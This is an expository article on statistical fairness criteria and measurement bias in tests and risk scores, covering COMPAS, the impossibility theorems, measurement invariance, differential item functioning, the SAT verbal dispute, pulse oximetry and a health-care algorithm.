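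Predictive parity requires that, among people who receive the same decision, the same share of each group has the good outcome:

P(Y = 1 | D = d, A) = P(Y = 1 | D = d, B), for d = 0 and d = 1.

Yeom and Tschantz proved that predictive parity places no useful limit on amplification. If half the members of each of two groups are qualified, and a college admits 99% of group A and 1% of group B by lottery, then half of those admitted and half of those refused are qualified in each group. Predictive parity therefore holds, even though the admission rates differ by 98 percentage points. The proof also covers groups with different qualification rates. The lottery is unrealistic, but it shows that satisfying predictive parity can't by itself rule out gross discrimination.

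A lack of amplification doesn't prove that a rule is fair either. If half of each group is qualified, a rule that is always right about group A and always wrong about group B admits half of each. Yeom and Tschantz accept this, and intend their criterion to provide evidence against a model, not to clear it.

### Assumptions between the two extremes

Neither WAE nor WYSIWYG is likely to be exactly true, so Yeom and Tschantz add a family of assumptions between them. Under the "α-hybrid" assumption, a fraction α of the recorded gap is real. The matching test allows a gap in decisions of at most α times the recorded gap. If the recorded gap is 15 points and α is one third, the decisions may differ by up to 5 points. When α is 0, the assumption is WAE and the test is demographic parity. WYSIWYG implies that α is 1, though α can also be 1 when the record is wrong about many individuals.

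Setting α too low reduces accuracy, and setting it too high allows amplification. In the example, a decision-maker who set α to 0 instead of one third could get at most 97.5% of decisions right.

The family also leaves out some ordinary situations. In case 3 the test shrinks a real gap of 12.5 points to 10, so α would have to be 1.25.

Yeom and Tschantz say that α should come from social research and public dialogue, which implies that the dataset doesn't contain it. Dunkelau and Duong (2022) make such a choice in *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction*, where they recommend equalised odds for systems that predict which students will need help, on the ground that WYSIWYG holds there. Although they don't think grading is unbiased, they argue that a student's final average follows from earlier grades, so differences in earlier grades explain differences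 in the final result. That is reasonable if the construct is the official average, but if the university wants to know who has learned the material, the biased grades make WYSIWYG false.

### How much label bias would overturn a finding?

Without a trusted measure, an investigator can still use sensitivity analysis to work out how biased the record would have to be to change the conclusion. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) applied this method to COMPAS, using data published by the news organisation ProPublica. The recorded outcome, rearrest, stands in for the construct, reoffending.

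Fogliato and colleagues begin with the "hidden recidivists", people who reoffended without being rearrested, and use h for their share of all white defendants. To keep the calculation simple, they assume that there are no false arrests and that the record is complete for Black defendants, so h represents the extra reoffending that goes unseen among white defendants. They then calculate the lowest and highest possible values of each error rate for a given h.

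In an invented group of 1,000 defendants, 400 are rearrested, 100 of them after a low-risk rating, so the recorded false negative rate is 25%. If another 100 reoffended undetected, h is 0.1. The tool missed 100 of 500 reoffenders (20%) if it rated all of those 100 high risk, and 200 of 500 (40%) if it rated them all low risk. The true rate is therefore between 20% and 40%, and the data can't narrow that range without another assumption.

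ProPublica criticised COMPAS for its unequal error rates, and its defenders replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning that people with the same score were rearrested at similar rates whatever their race. Fogliato and colleagues found this defence fragile. The data passed a standard statistical test of calibration, but would fail it if 20 white defendants with a score of 8 out of 10 were hidden recidivists. In a separate regression test, an h of 0.04 could be enough for the data to fail under some patterns, and 0.07 might be enough under every pattern.

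They also checked whether the unequal error rates would vanish if white and Black defendants really reoffended equally often. Equal reoffending rates would require an h of 0.12. The disparities in error rates would then be larger than the recorded ones for most ways of dividing the hidden recidivists between high-risk and low-risk ratings.

Label bias could also account for an apparent unfairness. Fogliato and colleagues built a risk score from Pennsylvania sentencing data, and it seemed to overestimate the risk of white offenders. The data recorded 13,552 of the 31,607 white offenders as reoffending. If another 1,001 had reoffended without being recorded, or 6.9% of all white reoffenders, the score could be calibrated.

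These amounts of bias would be enough in the least favourable arrangement. They aren't estimates of how much bias there is, and 20 people all having the same score is an extreme case. Whether the amounts are plausible depends on the crime. Fogliato and colleagues cite limited evidence that unequal policing is not a major factor in arrests for violence. The evidence that it affects arrests is much stronger for drugs. Surveys suggest that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, but Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it.

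Fawkes and colleagues turned this kind of analysis into a general tool, which reproduces the COMPAS bounds and lets the user change the assumptions. For example, if every reoffender in a group has the same chance of being recorded, the recorded ones are a random sample, and the range for the false negative rate shrinks to a single value. That assumption would fail if police watched some neighbourhoods more closely than others. Fawkes and colleagues warn that unrealistic assumptions give a false sense of security, and they advise starting with as few as possible to see which ones the result depends on.

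They also compared fairness measures across 14 standard datasets. Demographic parity was the most robust to errors in the data and predictive parity the most fragile. For one model trained to satisfy equalised odds on a census dataset, the possible violation reached its maximum when they allowed for 5% of outcomes being wrong and 5% of the population being missing. The robustness of demographic parity is not a reason to prefer it where WAE is false.

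An analysis that varies only one assumption may still rely too heavily on another. *Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions* (Leavitt, Bowers and Miratrix, 2026) varies two in a study of the use of force by New York police from 2003 to 2013. The police recorded only the encounters that led to a stop. If officers stop minority civilians on weaker grounds, the record omits some white civilians whom officers would have stopped had those civilians belonged to a minority. Officers used no force against these missing civilians. In the paper's small example, officers stop one minority civilian and one white civilian and use force on both, so the recorded difference in the rate of force is zero. Adding two missing white civilians lowers the white rate to one third and raises the difference to two thirds.

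Assuming plausible numbers of encounters were missing from the data, they found a substantial racial disparity in force. This disparity could come from how officers treat people, but it could also arise if officers who use force more readily patrol places where they meet more minority civilians. Modest differences of this kind would undo the conclusion that officers discriminate in using force. Census data show that most patrol areas vary enough in racial composition to make such differences possible, but not whether they occurred.

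## Why can error rates differ when neither the measurement nor the rule is biased?

In case 3 of the training programme, the test fails 10% of the qualified applicants in each group, although group B has fewer qualified applicants. The error rates match because the example sorts people only into qualified and unqualified. Real ability comes in degrees, and a test is more likely to fail someone who barely meets the standard than someone far above it. If one group's qualified members tend to be closer to the standard than the other's, the test will fail a larger share of them, even though it treats any two equally able people alike.

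Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008) proved in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance* that when groups differ in average ability, their error rates normally differ too, so equalised odds can fail even without structural bias in the test or direct discrimination in the rule.

### One test and one cut-off

In their model, ability is a continuous quantity θ, and a person's test score is

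X = τ + λθ + ε.

Here τ is the expected score of someone with an ability of 0, and λ is the number of points each extra unit of ability adds. The error ε covers luck, a bad night's sleep and anything else unrelated to ability. It averages zero, and its spread is the same at every level of ability. Ability within each group and error both follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions.

A test has measurement invariance if people with the same ability have the same distribution of scores, whatever their group. In this model, that means τ, λ and the spread of ε don't depend on group. If τ were 5 points lower for group B, people in B would score 5 points lower on average than equally able people in A, which is structural bias.

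People are suitable if their ability θ exceeds a standard θc. The selector can't see θ, so the rule accepts everyone whose score exceeds a single cut-off Xc. Four percentages describe how accurate this selection is, and the last two columns give their values in case 3.

| Measure | Meaning | Case 3, A | Case 3, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of suitable people who are accepted | 90% | 90% |
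| Specificity | Share of unsuitable people who are rejected | 90% | 90% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of accepted people who are suitable | 90% | 84.4% |
| Negative predictive value | Share of rejected people who are unsuitable | 90% | 93.8% |

The false negative rate is 1 minus the sensitivity, and the false positive rate is 1 minus the specificity. If all four percentages are the same in every group, the procedure has what Borsboom and colleagues call selection invariance.

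Their theorem concerns two groups with the same spread of ability, where group H has a higher average than group L. If the test has measurement invariance, sensitivity and positive predictive value are higher in H, while specificity and negative predictive value are higher in L. Several colleagues they asked had expected measurement invariance to guarantee selection invariance.

### People close to the cut-off

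A small example from the same paper shows where the difference in sensitivity comes from. Everyone in it is suitable, with an ability of either 1 or 2, and the standard and the cut-off are both 0. The expected score equals ability, and the error has a standard deviation of 1. In both groups, someone with an ability of 1 has a 16% chance of scoring below 0, and someone with an ability of 2 has a 2% chance.

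In group L, 80% of people have an ability of 1 and 20% have an ability of 2. In group H the percentages are reversed. The false negative rates are

L: 0.8 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.02 ≈ 0.13

H: 0.2 × 0.16 + 0.8 × 0.02 ≈ 0.05

So the test wrongly rejects 13% of L and 5% of H, although nobody's chance depends on their group.

This is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds inside every subgroup disappears or reverses in the combined data. Borsboom and colleagues illustrate it with 50 women and 50 men looking for work. The police hire 80% of applicants and the fire department hires 30%, regardless of sex. If 40 of the women and 10 of the men apply to the police, and the rest apply to the fire department, 35 women and 20 men get jobs. More women are hired because more of them applied where the odds were better, not because either employer favours women. In the testing example, levels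 of ability correspond to the two employers.

The predictive values differ for another reason, regression towards the mean. A high score can come from high ability or good luck, and luck is more often the explanation in a group where high ability is rarer. Accepted members of L are therefore more often unsuitable.

People who count errors in different ways can disagree about which group fares worse under the same set of decisions. The test rejects a larger share of suitable people in L than in H, but among the people it rejects, a larger share of those in H are suitable.

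To estimate how large the gaps might be, Borsboom and colleagues simulated two groups of equal size whose average abilities were one standard deviation apart. They accepted the top 5% or 25% of the combined pool and varied the test's reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in ability. Sensitivity consistently differed between the groups by 5 to 10 percentage points. The gap in positive predictive value grew as reliability fell, and reached about 20 points.

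SAT scores typically have a reliability above 0.8 in the general population, and often above 0.9, but they are less reliable among the applicants to any one college. Students choose where to apply partly by their scores, so these applicants are more alike than the population is. Measurement error may therefore be a larger problem in admissions than the population figures suggest.

A more precise test would shrink the gaps in error rates, especially if it were more precise near the cut-off. Borsboom and colleagues suggest giving everyone who scores close to the cut-off, in either group, extra questions of about that difficulty. This would reduce the gaps without eliminating them, and would keep measurement invariance. *The Invariance Paradox* (2020) supports the idea, finding that the point on the ability scale where a test is most precise may matter more than its overall reliability.

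### A correction and a more general proof

In *Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited*, Heesen and Romeijn (2022) corrected the results of the 2008 paper, which Romeijn had co-written. The main mistake concerned groups that differ in both the average and the spread of their abilities. In one class of such cases, specificity and negative predictive value are higher in the group with the larger spread, whereas the 2008 paper had them higher in the group with the smaller spread. The corrected result makes sense because a wide spread puts more of a group's unsuitable members far below the standard, where the test rarely passes them.

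The 2008 paper had also set the standard θc to zero, supposedly without loss of generality. In fact, the direction of the gaps depends on how far each group's average μ lies from the standard, measured in that group's own standard deviations σ:

(μ − θc)/σ

If the group with the larger spread has the higher value, it has the higher sensitivity and positive predictive value. If it has the lower value, it has the higher specificity and negative predictive value. Either way, some of the four percentages differ, so the conflict with selection invariance remains after the correction.

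Heesen and Romeijn then proved the theorem under much weaker assumptions. Test scores no longer have to rise in a straight line with ability or have normally distributed errors. The chance of acceptance only has to rise with ability and depend on nothing else about the person. Ability can follow any log-concave distribution, meaning that the logarithm of its density curve never bends upwards, as long as the groups' curves have the same basic shape. The normal, uniform and exponential distributions qualify, but a distribution with two separate peaks doesn't. The two-valued ability in case 3 doesn't qualify either, so the equal error rates there don't contradict the theorem.

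When the spreads are equal, the one exception is a distribution with an exponential upper tail, where sensitivity can be the same in both groups. The people above the standard are then spread out in the same way wherever the standard falls, so neither group's suitable members are closer to it.

### The conflict over base rates

Computer scientists reached a similar conclusion, apparently independently, during the argument over COMPAS, the tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used an identity that holds for any yes-or-no prediction. Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its members who have the outcome. Write FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV for the positive predictive value. Then

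FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same positive predictive value but different base rates, their false positive rates and false negative rates can't both be the same unless every positive prediction is correct.

In the data that ProPublica published, the recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. COMPAS had about the same PPV for both groups at the relevant cut-offs. Even if the false negative rates had also been equal, the identity implies that the false positive rate would have been about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual false positive rate was nearly twice as high for Black defendants, and their false negative rate was much lower.

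Case 3 also satisfies the identity, but with equal error rates and unequal predictive values. To raise B's PPV to A's 90% while still passing 90% of B's qualified applicants, the programme would have to pass only 6% of B's unqualified applicants, compared with 10% of A's.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that estimate a probability. They considered three conditions:

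- **Calibration:** in each group, 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 have the outcome, and likewise for every other score.
- **Balance for the positive class:** people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the negative class:** people who don't have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. To see why, let y be the average score of people with the outcome and x the average score of people without it. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so

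py + (1 − p)x = p, which gives x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y).

If two groups have different values of p but the same x and y, then y must be 1 and x must be 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that the conditions can nearly hold only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. These results apply whether a person or a program assigns the scores.

These results concern only how many people in each group have the outcome, but the 2008 theorem also depends on how far people are from the standard. In the example with abilities of 1 and 2, everyone is suitable, so the base rate is 100% in both groups, yet the false negative rates differ. Heesen and Romeijn explain that measurement invariance is a stronger assumption than those behind the base-rate results and leads to a stronger conclusion. When the groups have equal spreads, all four percentages generally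 differ, whereas with unequal base rates alone the error rates could still match.

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that when the distribution of true risk differs between groups, even perfectly accurate estimates of each person's risk produce different error rates at a single threshold. They call this infra-marginality, and it also affects tests for discrimination that compare outcomes, such as how often police searches find something. Forcing the error rates to match often means treating some low-risk members of one group as high-risk and some high-risk members of another as low-risk. They therefore usually prefer to apply one threshold for everyone to the best available estimates of risk. Their argument depends on outcomes being recorded accurately, which they acknowledge may not be true of arrests.

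### The older dispute over test bias

Psychologists had argued over similar conflicts since the 1960s. In *Test Bias*, Cleary (1966) called a test biased if it consistently predicts outcomes that are too high or too low for members of a group. To check for this, researchers fit a separate regression line for each group, which predicts college grades from test scores. If the lines coincide, the test is unbiased by this definition.

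Cleary applied this definition to the SAT scores of Black and white students at three colleges. At two of them, the lines did not differ significantly. At the third, the scores predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned, so by this definition the SAT was slightly biased in their favour. A 1968 article on the study made the definition highly influential.

*50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the rival definitions of fairness that followed. Nancy Cole proposed equal sensitivity in 1973, and Petersen and Novick considered what computer scientists now call equalised odds in 1976. Richard Darlington had already shown in 1971 that several of the definitions were incompatible, by expressing them as correlations. Suppose grades have a correlation of 0.2 with group membership and 0.5 with test scores. Cleary's criterion then requires a correlation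 of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 between group and test score. A
 criterion that group make no difference to the scores of people with the same grades instead requires a correlation of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The two criteria agree only if the test predicts grades perfectly or group has no correlation with grades.

Darlington compared recorded scores with recorded grades. In 1997 the psychometrician Roger Millsap proved that Cleary's criterion also generally conflicts with measurement invariance, which concerns the unobserved ability. Borsboom (2006) summarises the result in *The Attack of the Psychometricians*: if two groups differ in average ability and their regression lines coincide, the test must be biased as a measurement, so a test with measurement invariance will generally produce different lines for the two groups.

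Regression towards the mean explains this too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that average ability is 100 in group H and 90 in group L, and that an unbiased test on the same scale has a reliability of 0.8 within each group. The best estimate of a person's ability is 0.8 times their score plus 0.2 times their group's average. For two people who both score 110, the estimates are

H: 0.8 × 110 + 0.2 × 100 = 108

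L: 0.8 × 110 + 0.2 × 90 = 106

If grades depend only on ability, the person from L will on average earn slightly lower grades than the person from H with the same score. A single line for both groups would predict grades that are too high for L, so the test would be biased in L's favour by Cleary's criterion. The two groups' lines would coincide if everyone in L scored 2.5 points lower on the test, because a score of 110 in L would then also indicate an ability of 108. The test would then meet Cleary's criterion even though it gave members of L lower scores than equally able members of H.

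The case for Cleary's criterion is that anyone with scores and grades can check it, and that it concerns the prediction of performance, which is what colleges and employers use tests for. If the groups' regression lines coincide, a given score predicts the same performance for every group. Chouldechova points out that calibration plays the same role for risk scores. Influential professional guidelines endorsed equal regression lines in 1999 and 2003, although Millsap's proof had appeared in 1997.

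Whether a test appears biased depends on which outcome the investigator chooses and when they measure it, and the recorded outcome may itself be biased. The conclusion can also reverse if the investigator predicts test scores from grades instead of grades from test scores. Members of a minority may earn lower grades than others with the same score, and also have lower scores than others with the same grades, so the same data would suggest bias in opposite directions. Good calibration doesn't rule out discrimination either. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that ignores applicants' incomes and credit histories and estimates risk from their neighbourhood alone. If both groups default at the same rate within each neighbourhood, the estimates are calibrated, yet the bank can use them to refuse creditworthy people in poor areas.

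Borsboom and colleagues prefer to define an unbiased test by measurement invariance, because it compares people with the same ability. In practice, ability can't be observed, so investigators have to infer it with a statistical model. Borsboom and colleagues also deny that measurement invariance is enough to determine whether a selection procedure is fair, since their theorem shows that an unbiased test can be less accurate for one group.

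The choice of criterion has affected what psychologists conclude from real data. In 2000 John Hunter and Frank Schmidt declared that "the issue of test bias is scientifically dead", on the ground that regression lines rarely differed between groups. Borsboom replied that, given Millsap's proof, matching lines are a reason to investigate the tests further. If the groups really differ in ability, matching lines are evidence of bias.

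Many later studies did find different lines, with test scores predicting higher grades for ethnic minorities than they earned. An unbiased test could produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't show that the tests were unbiased. In *High-Stakes Testing Case Study*, Culpepper, Aguinis and colleagues (2019) examined measurement and prediction together, using data from students who enrolled at 176 American colleges between 2006 and 2008. Nearly a quarter of the statistically significant differences in the height of the lines stopped being significant once the researchers allowed for measurement error. They also found signs of bias in the SAT's mathematics section, where Black students scored on average nearly a third of a standard deviation lower than white students with the same estimated ability. This estimate assumes that at least one of the other measures is unbiased, so it is less direct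 than a comparison of grades.

### Reading a gap in error rates

If a test wrongly fails 10% of qualified applicants in group A and 15% in group B, an auditor can't tell from these rates alone whether the test is biased. Suppose that some of the training programme's qualified applicants are strong and the rest are borderline. The table gives invented numbers for A and three possibilities for B.

| | Qualified applicants who are strong | Strong applicants who pass | Borderline applicants who pass | False negative rate |
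|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 75% | 95% | 75% | 10% |
| Group B, unbiased test, fewer strong applicants | 50% | 95% | 75% | 15% |
| Group B, test biased against B | 75% | 95% | 55% | 15% |
| Group B, test biased towards B, fewer strong applicants | 50% | 95% | 85% | 10% |

The 15% occurs once without bias and once with it. In the last row, the error rates are equal, but borderline applicants from A have a worse chance than equally able applicants from B. Comparing the groups' error rates therefore doesn't show whether a test is biased.

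The direction of a gap in error rates may not show whether the test is biased. When the groups have equal spreads of ability, an unbiased test has lower sensitivity and higher specificity in the group with the lower average, but so does a test that lowers everyone's score in that group by the same amount. If both sensitivity and specificity were lower in the group, a lower average alone couldn't explain it, and the auditor could look for a smaller spread of ability or a noisier test.

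COMPAS rated Black defendants high-risk more often than white defendants, both among those recorded as reoffending and among those who were not. One would expect this pattern if the tool was unbiased and the average risk was really higher among Black defendants, but also if the tool overstated their risk.

A biased test can create gaps between equally able groups, as in case 1. Lai and Zhang (2021), in *Classification Accuracy of Multidimensional Tests*, give a hypothetical example in which biased questions make one group twice as likely to be accepted as the other. To show that bias caused a real gap, an investigator has to compare people of equal ability, using methods designed to test for measurement invariance. Millsap and Meredith (1992), in *Inferential conditions in the statistical detection of measurement bias*, concluded that studies relying only on observed scores and outcomes can't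 in general show whether a test is biased.

Whatever its cause, a gap measured against a sound standard shows that qualified members of one group are wrongly rejected more often. Different cut-offs for the two groups could reduce the gap, but then people with the same score would get different decisions. Borsboom and colleagues are reluctant to accept this in a competition for places, but they also worry about using a single cut-off. With an unbiased test and a single cut-off, a larger share of the people accepted from the lower-scoring group will turn out to be unsuitable. Others may notice that members of this group drop out more often and treat that as grounds for prejudice, which could harm the group's later performance.

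## How is bias in a measurement detected?

To show that a test is biased, an investigator has to compare equally able people from different groups, even though ability can't be observed directly. To check a question for bias, psychometricians usually match people on their answers to the rest of the test. A better measure, if one exists, can also reveal errors in the first. If neither method is possible, an investigator can still examine whether a proxy behaves as a measure of the construct should.

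### Comparing one question with the rest of the test

A question shows differential item functioning (DIF) if people with the same level of the construct have different chances of answering it correctly depending on their group. A gap in raw success rates isn't enough to show DIF, since one group may know more. Briggs's tutorial *Differential Item Functioning* uses a mathematics test taken by 755 female and 745 male students. On one question, 47% of the female students and 55% of the male students answered correctly, but the difference was negligible among students with similar total scores. On another, the rates were 57% and 70%, and a moderate difference remained among students with similar total scores.

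Dorans (2010), in *Unfair Treatment vs. Confirmation Bias?*, describes a method called standardization, which the Educational Testing Service (ETS) applies to the SAT. To check a question for bias against group B, an analyst

1. sorts everyone by total score,
2. finds the share of group A who answered the question correctly at each score,
3. averages those shares, giving each score the weight it has in group B, and
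4. subtracts the result from B's actual success rate.

Suppose 60% of group B have low total scores and 40% have high ones, and 30% of group A's low scorers and 80% of its high scorers answered the question correctly. If B's members did as well on the question as A's members with the same total scores, B's success rate would be 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 80% = 50%. If it is actually 44%, the question shows differential item functioning (DIF) of −6 percentage points.

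ETS screens new questions with a related method, the Mantel-Haenszel procedure, which compares odds. Let α be the odds of a correct answer in group A divided by the odds in group B, combined over all levels of the total score. ETS converts this to

Δ = −2.35 ln α.

Values of Δ between −1 and 1 count as negligible, and values beyond 1.5 in either direction count as large. If A's members have twice the odds of answering a question correctly as B's members with the same total score, Δ is −1.63, and ETS would try to avoid the question.

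DIF doesn't prove that a question is unfair. Someone still has to work out why the groups differ and whether the reason is part of what the test should measure. Different methods also don't always flag the same questions. Borsboom's *When Does Measurement Invariance Matter?* compares five analyses of the same answers to a 21-question test of mental functioning, which doctors gave to English and Spanish speakers. All five analyses classified only nine questions the same way, five as unbiased and four as biased. English speakers found it easier to name the season, the state and the city. Spanish speakers found it easier to repeat a phrase, probably because "no ifs, ands, or buts" is harder to say than its Spanish translation.

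These biases almost exactly cancelled out in the total score, so removing the four questions could have made the whole test more biased. Borsboom also points out that no two groups are likely to find a question exactly equally hard, so with enough test-takers almost every question would show statistically significant bias. Analysts have to decide how much bias matters for their purpose.

### Fitting a model to the whole test

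Multi-group factor analysis looks for the same kind of bias by modelling all the questions together. It applies the equation from the previous section, X = τ + λθ + ε, to each question, with θ as the construct. The analyst then fits a series of increasingly strict models:

1. The same questions reflect the same construct in both groups, but everything else may differ.
2. Each question's λ, the number of points that an extra unit of the construct adds, is the same in both groups.
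3. Each question's τ, the expected score of someone with a θ of 0, is also the same.
4. The spread of the errors is the same too.

If a model fits the data clearly worse than the previous one, the analyst looks for the questions responsible. A test that passes the third step has "scalar invariance". Many researchers consider this sufficient, because equally able people then get the same score on average, whatever their group.

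As the previous section showed, people with the same score can still differ in expected ability. Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, gives a formula for the difference. Take group H as the reference, and let κ be the difference in average ability between group L and group H. Let ω be the reliability of the test in each group, and C the distance of the score above H's average, in units of ability. The expected difference in ability between a member of L and a member of H with the same score is

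κ(1 − ω_L) + (ω_L − ω_H)C.

In the earlier example, the averages were 100 and 90, the reliability was 0.8 in both groups, and both people scored 110. The formula gives −10 × 0.2 = −2, which matches the difference between the estimates of 106 and 108. If the reliability in L were only 0.7, the difference would grow to −10 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 10 = −4.

This is also a problem for DIF methods that match people on their total scores, because the matched people may not be equally able. *Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) explains that the total score contains all the available information about ability only under the Rasch model, in which questions differ in difficulty but are equally good at distinguishing stronger from weaker test-takers. When the Rasch model doesn't hold, a real difference in ability between the groups can make an unbiased question appear biased.

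### The dispute over the SAT's verbal questions

In 2003 Roy Freedle, a researcher at ETS, reported that Black students did worse on the easy questions in the SAT's verbal section, and better on the hard ones, than white students with the same total score. Freedle suggested that easy questions use everyday expressions that white students pick up at home, whereas everyone has to learn the hard words by studying. He proposed giving colleges a second score for minority students, based on the harder half of the test. He calculated that this score would raise some students' verbal results by 200 to 300 points and reduce the average gap between white and minority students by a third.

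Dorans, who also worked at ETS, objected that much of this effect came from a calculation error. Freedle had divided the number of correct answers by the number of students who attempted each question, ignoring those who left it blank. Suppose 40% of each of two groups answer a late question correctly, but everyone in the first group attempts it while half of the second group skip it. Among those who attempt it, the second group's success rate is 80%, so it appears to have done twice as well. When Dorans counted the blanks, the advantage on hard questions shrank greatly.

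Santelices and Wilson (2010) repeated the analysis with newer tests and addressed some of the criticisms in *Unfair Treatment?*. They found the pattern again in the verbal section for Black students. Inside Higher Ed reported that they did not find it in mathematics or for Latino students. Their samples came from California, and each included only about 700 to 900 Black students.

Dorans replied with nationwide data on one of the same tests, covering 28,753 Black and 227,931 white students. Across the test's 78 verbal questions, the DIF for Black students ranged from −9 to +6 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 3. Most of the questions therefore showed little bias relative to the rest of the test.

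The pattern was weaker and less stable than the California data had suggested. Santelices and Wilson had found a correlation of −0.41 between a question's DIF and the share of students who answered it correctly. In another sample, which got the same questions in a different order, it was −0.14. Dorans emphasises a national correlation of −0.18, which is based on Black students' success rate alone. The correlation in Dorans's table is −0.29 when difficulty is based on all students' success rate, as it was in Santelices and Wilson's analysis.

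Dorans never denied that DIF was related to difficulty. Kulick and Hu (1989) had already found this relationship at ETS, in *Examining the Relationship Between Differential Item Functioning and Item Difficulty*. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, published by the testing organisation ACT, lists later replications with other statistical methods. The remaining disagreement is over what causes the relationship and how much it matters. Some critics think it comes from weaker students guessing on hard questions.

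In *The Revised SAT Score and Its Potential Benefits*, Santelices and Wilson (2015) used data on students from California's public schools to test Freedle's remedy, the second score. It was not significantly better than the ordinary score at predicting college results or improving minority students' chances of admission.

Neither side in the dispute could establish whether the verbal section as a whole underestimated Black students. DIF compares students with the same total score, so a group that does worse on some questions must do better on others. The average DIF in Dorans's table is zero, as expected whether or not the whole section was biased.

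### When every question has the same bias

The same difficulty affects methods that model ability directly. In a common model, the log odds that someone from group B answers question j correctly are

a_j θ + d_j + δ_j,

where θ is the person's ability, a_j is how strongly the question depends on ability, d_j is how easy it is, and δ_j is its bias for or against group B. Suppose that every a_j is 1 and every δ_j is −0.5. Group B would then give exactly the same answers as if every question were fair and all its members were 0.5 less able. Nothing in the answers can distinguish the two explanations.

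Analysts have to assume that some questions, called anchors, are unbiased, and they can get the wrong result if that assumption is false. In an example from Wallin and Huang, the first three of five questions are fair, and the last two favour group B by 0.6 and 0.8. If the analyst uses the fifth question as the anchor, group B appears 0.8 more able than it is. The three fair questions then appear biased against B by 0.8, and this false account fits the data exactly as well as the true one.

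Some methods select the anchors automatically. One picks the explanation with the smallest sum of absolute biases. When all questions have the same a_j, this means assuming that the median question is fair. The method gives the right answer in Wallin and Huang's example because most of its questions are fair. But if three of five questions were biased against B by 0.5, the method would treat those three as fair and the other two as favouring B.

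Another approach, comparing pairs of questions, needs no anchor. It can show that one question is harder for B relative to another, but not which of the two is biased.

In case 1 of the training programme, the entrance test fails more of group B's qualified applicants. If every question disadvantaged B equally, neither DIF analysis nor factor analysis would detect the bias, and the answers would look like those in case 3, where fewer of B's applicants are qualified. To tell the two cases apart, the programme would need evidence from outside the test, such as the trusted retest of 200 applicants described earlier.

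### Checking a measurement against a better one

Pulse oximeters clip onto a finger and use light to estimate how much oxygen the blood is carrying. A laboratory test of arterial blood measures this more accurately. Sjoding, Dickson and colleagues (2020), in *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement*, compared the two in hospital patients. When the oximeter gave a fairly reassuring reading of 92% to 96%, the blood test showed a dangerously low level, below 88%, in 11.7% of cases for Black patients and 3.6% for white patients. In a second set of data, from many hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%.

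These figures alone don't quite prove that the device is biased. If Black patients in these hospitals had lower oxygen levels on average, even an unbiased but imprecise device would miss more low levels among Black patients with a given reading. A stricter test holds the true level constant and compares the readings. Researchers can do this by lowering volunteers' oxygen under controlled conditions and taking both measurements.

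Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* reports that researchers first described problems with pulse oximeters in people with darker skin nearly 40 years ago. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) now accepts that the devices' accuracy appears to differ with skin colour. It proposed new tests in *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), which was still a draft in April 2026 and would not be binding. According to RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists, the draft asks manufacturers to test the devices on more people and to classify participants' skin colour on a standard scale.

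Researchers can also detect label bias by using a better measure. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The program was meant to find the patients with the greatest medical needs, but it predicted the cost of their care. The researchers also had medical records, so they could count each patient's chronic illnesses.

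The program automatically selected patients whose scores were in the top 3%. At that threshold, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients averaged 3.8. Comparing scores with costs would not have revealed the problem, because Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. The researchers estimated that giving equally ill patients the same chance of selection would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

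Illness at a given score can differ between groups even when the score is unbiased, as with the oximeter readings. But Obermeyer and colleagues also compared patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, and found that care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients. Cost therefore understated Black patients' needs, probably in large part because they had poorer access to care. Even the count of illnesses may be biased, since a doctor has to diagnose an illness before it appears in the records. If Black patients have more undiagnosed illness, the real gap is larger than the one in the study.

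To test whether the choice of label was responsible, the researchers trained new models on the same data and changed only the outcome they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk patients when the models predicted total cost, and 26.7% when they predicted the number of active chronic illnesses. The researchers then worked with the program's manufacturer on national data from about 3.7 million patients. Combining predictions of cost and health removed 84% of the excess illness among Black patients compared with white patients with the same score.

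### Arguing about what a proxy measures

Often there is no better measure for comparison. Jacobs and Wallach propose borrowing questions that social scientists ask about any measurement. One is whether repeated measurements of the same thing agree, which is called reliability. In their example, the British benefits system measured claimants' monthly income by adding up their wages over a one-month period. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits. The measured income depended on when the period began, although the person's salary hadn't changed.

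Other questions concern validity, meaning whether the measurements represent the construct. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven types of validity, which the table applies to cost as a measure of medical need.

| Type of validity | Question | Cost as a measure of need |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the measurements look plausible? | Yes, since sicker people usually need more expensive care |
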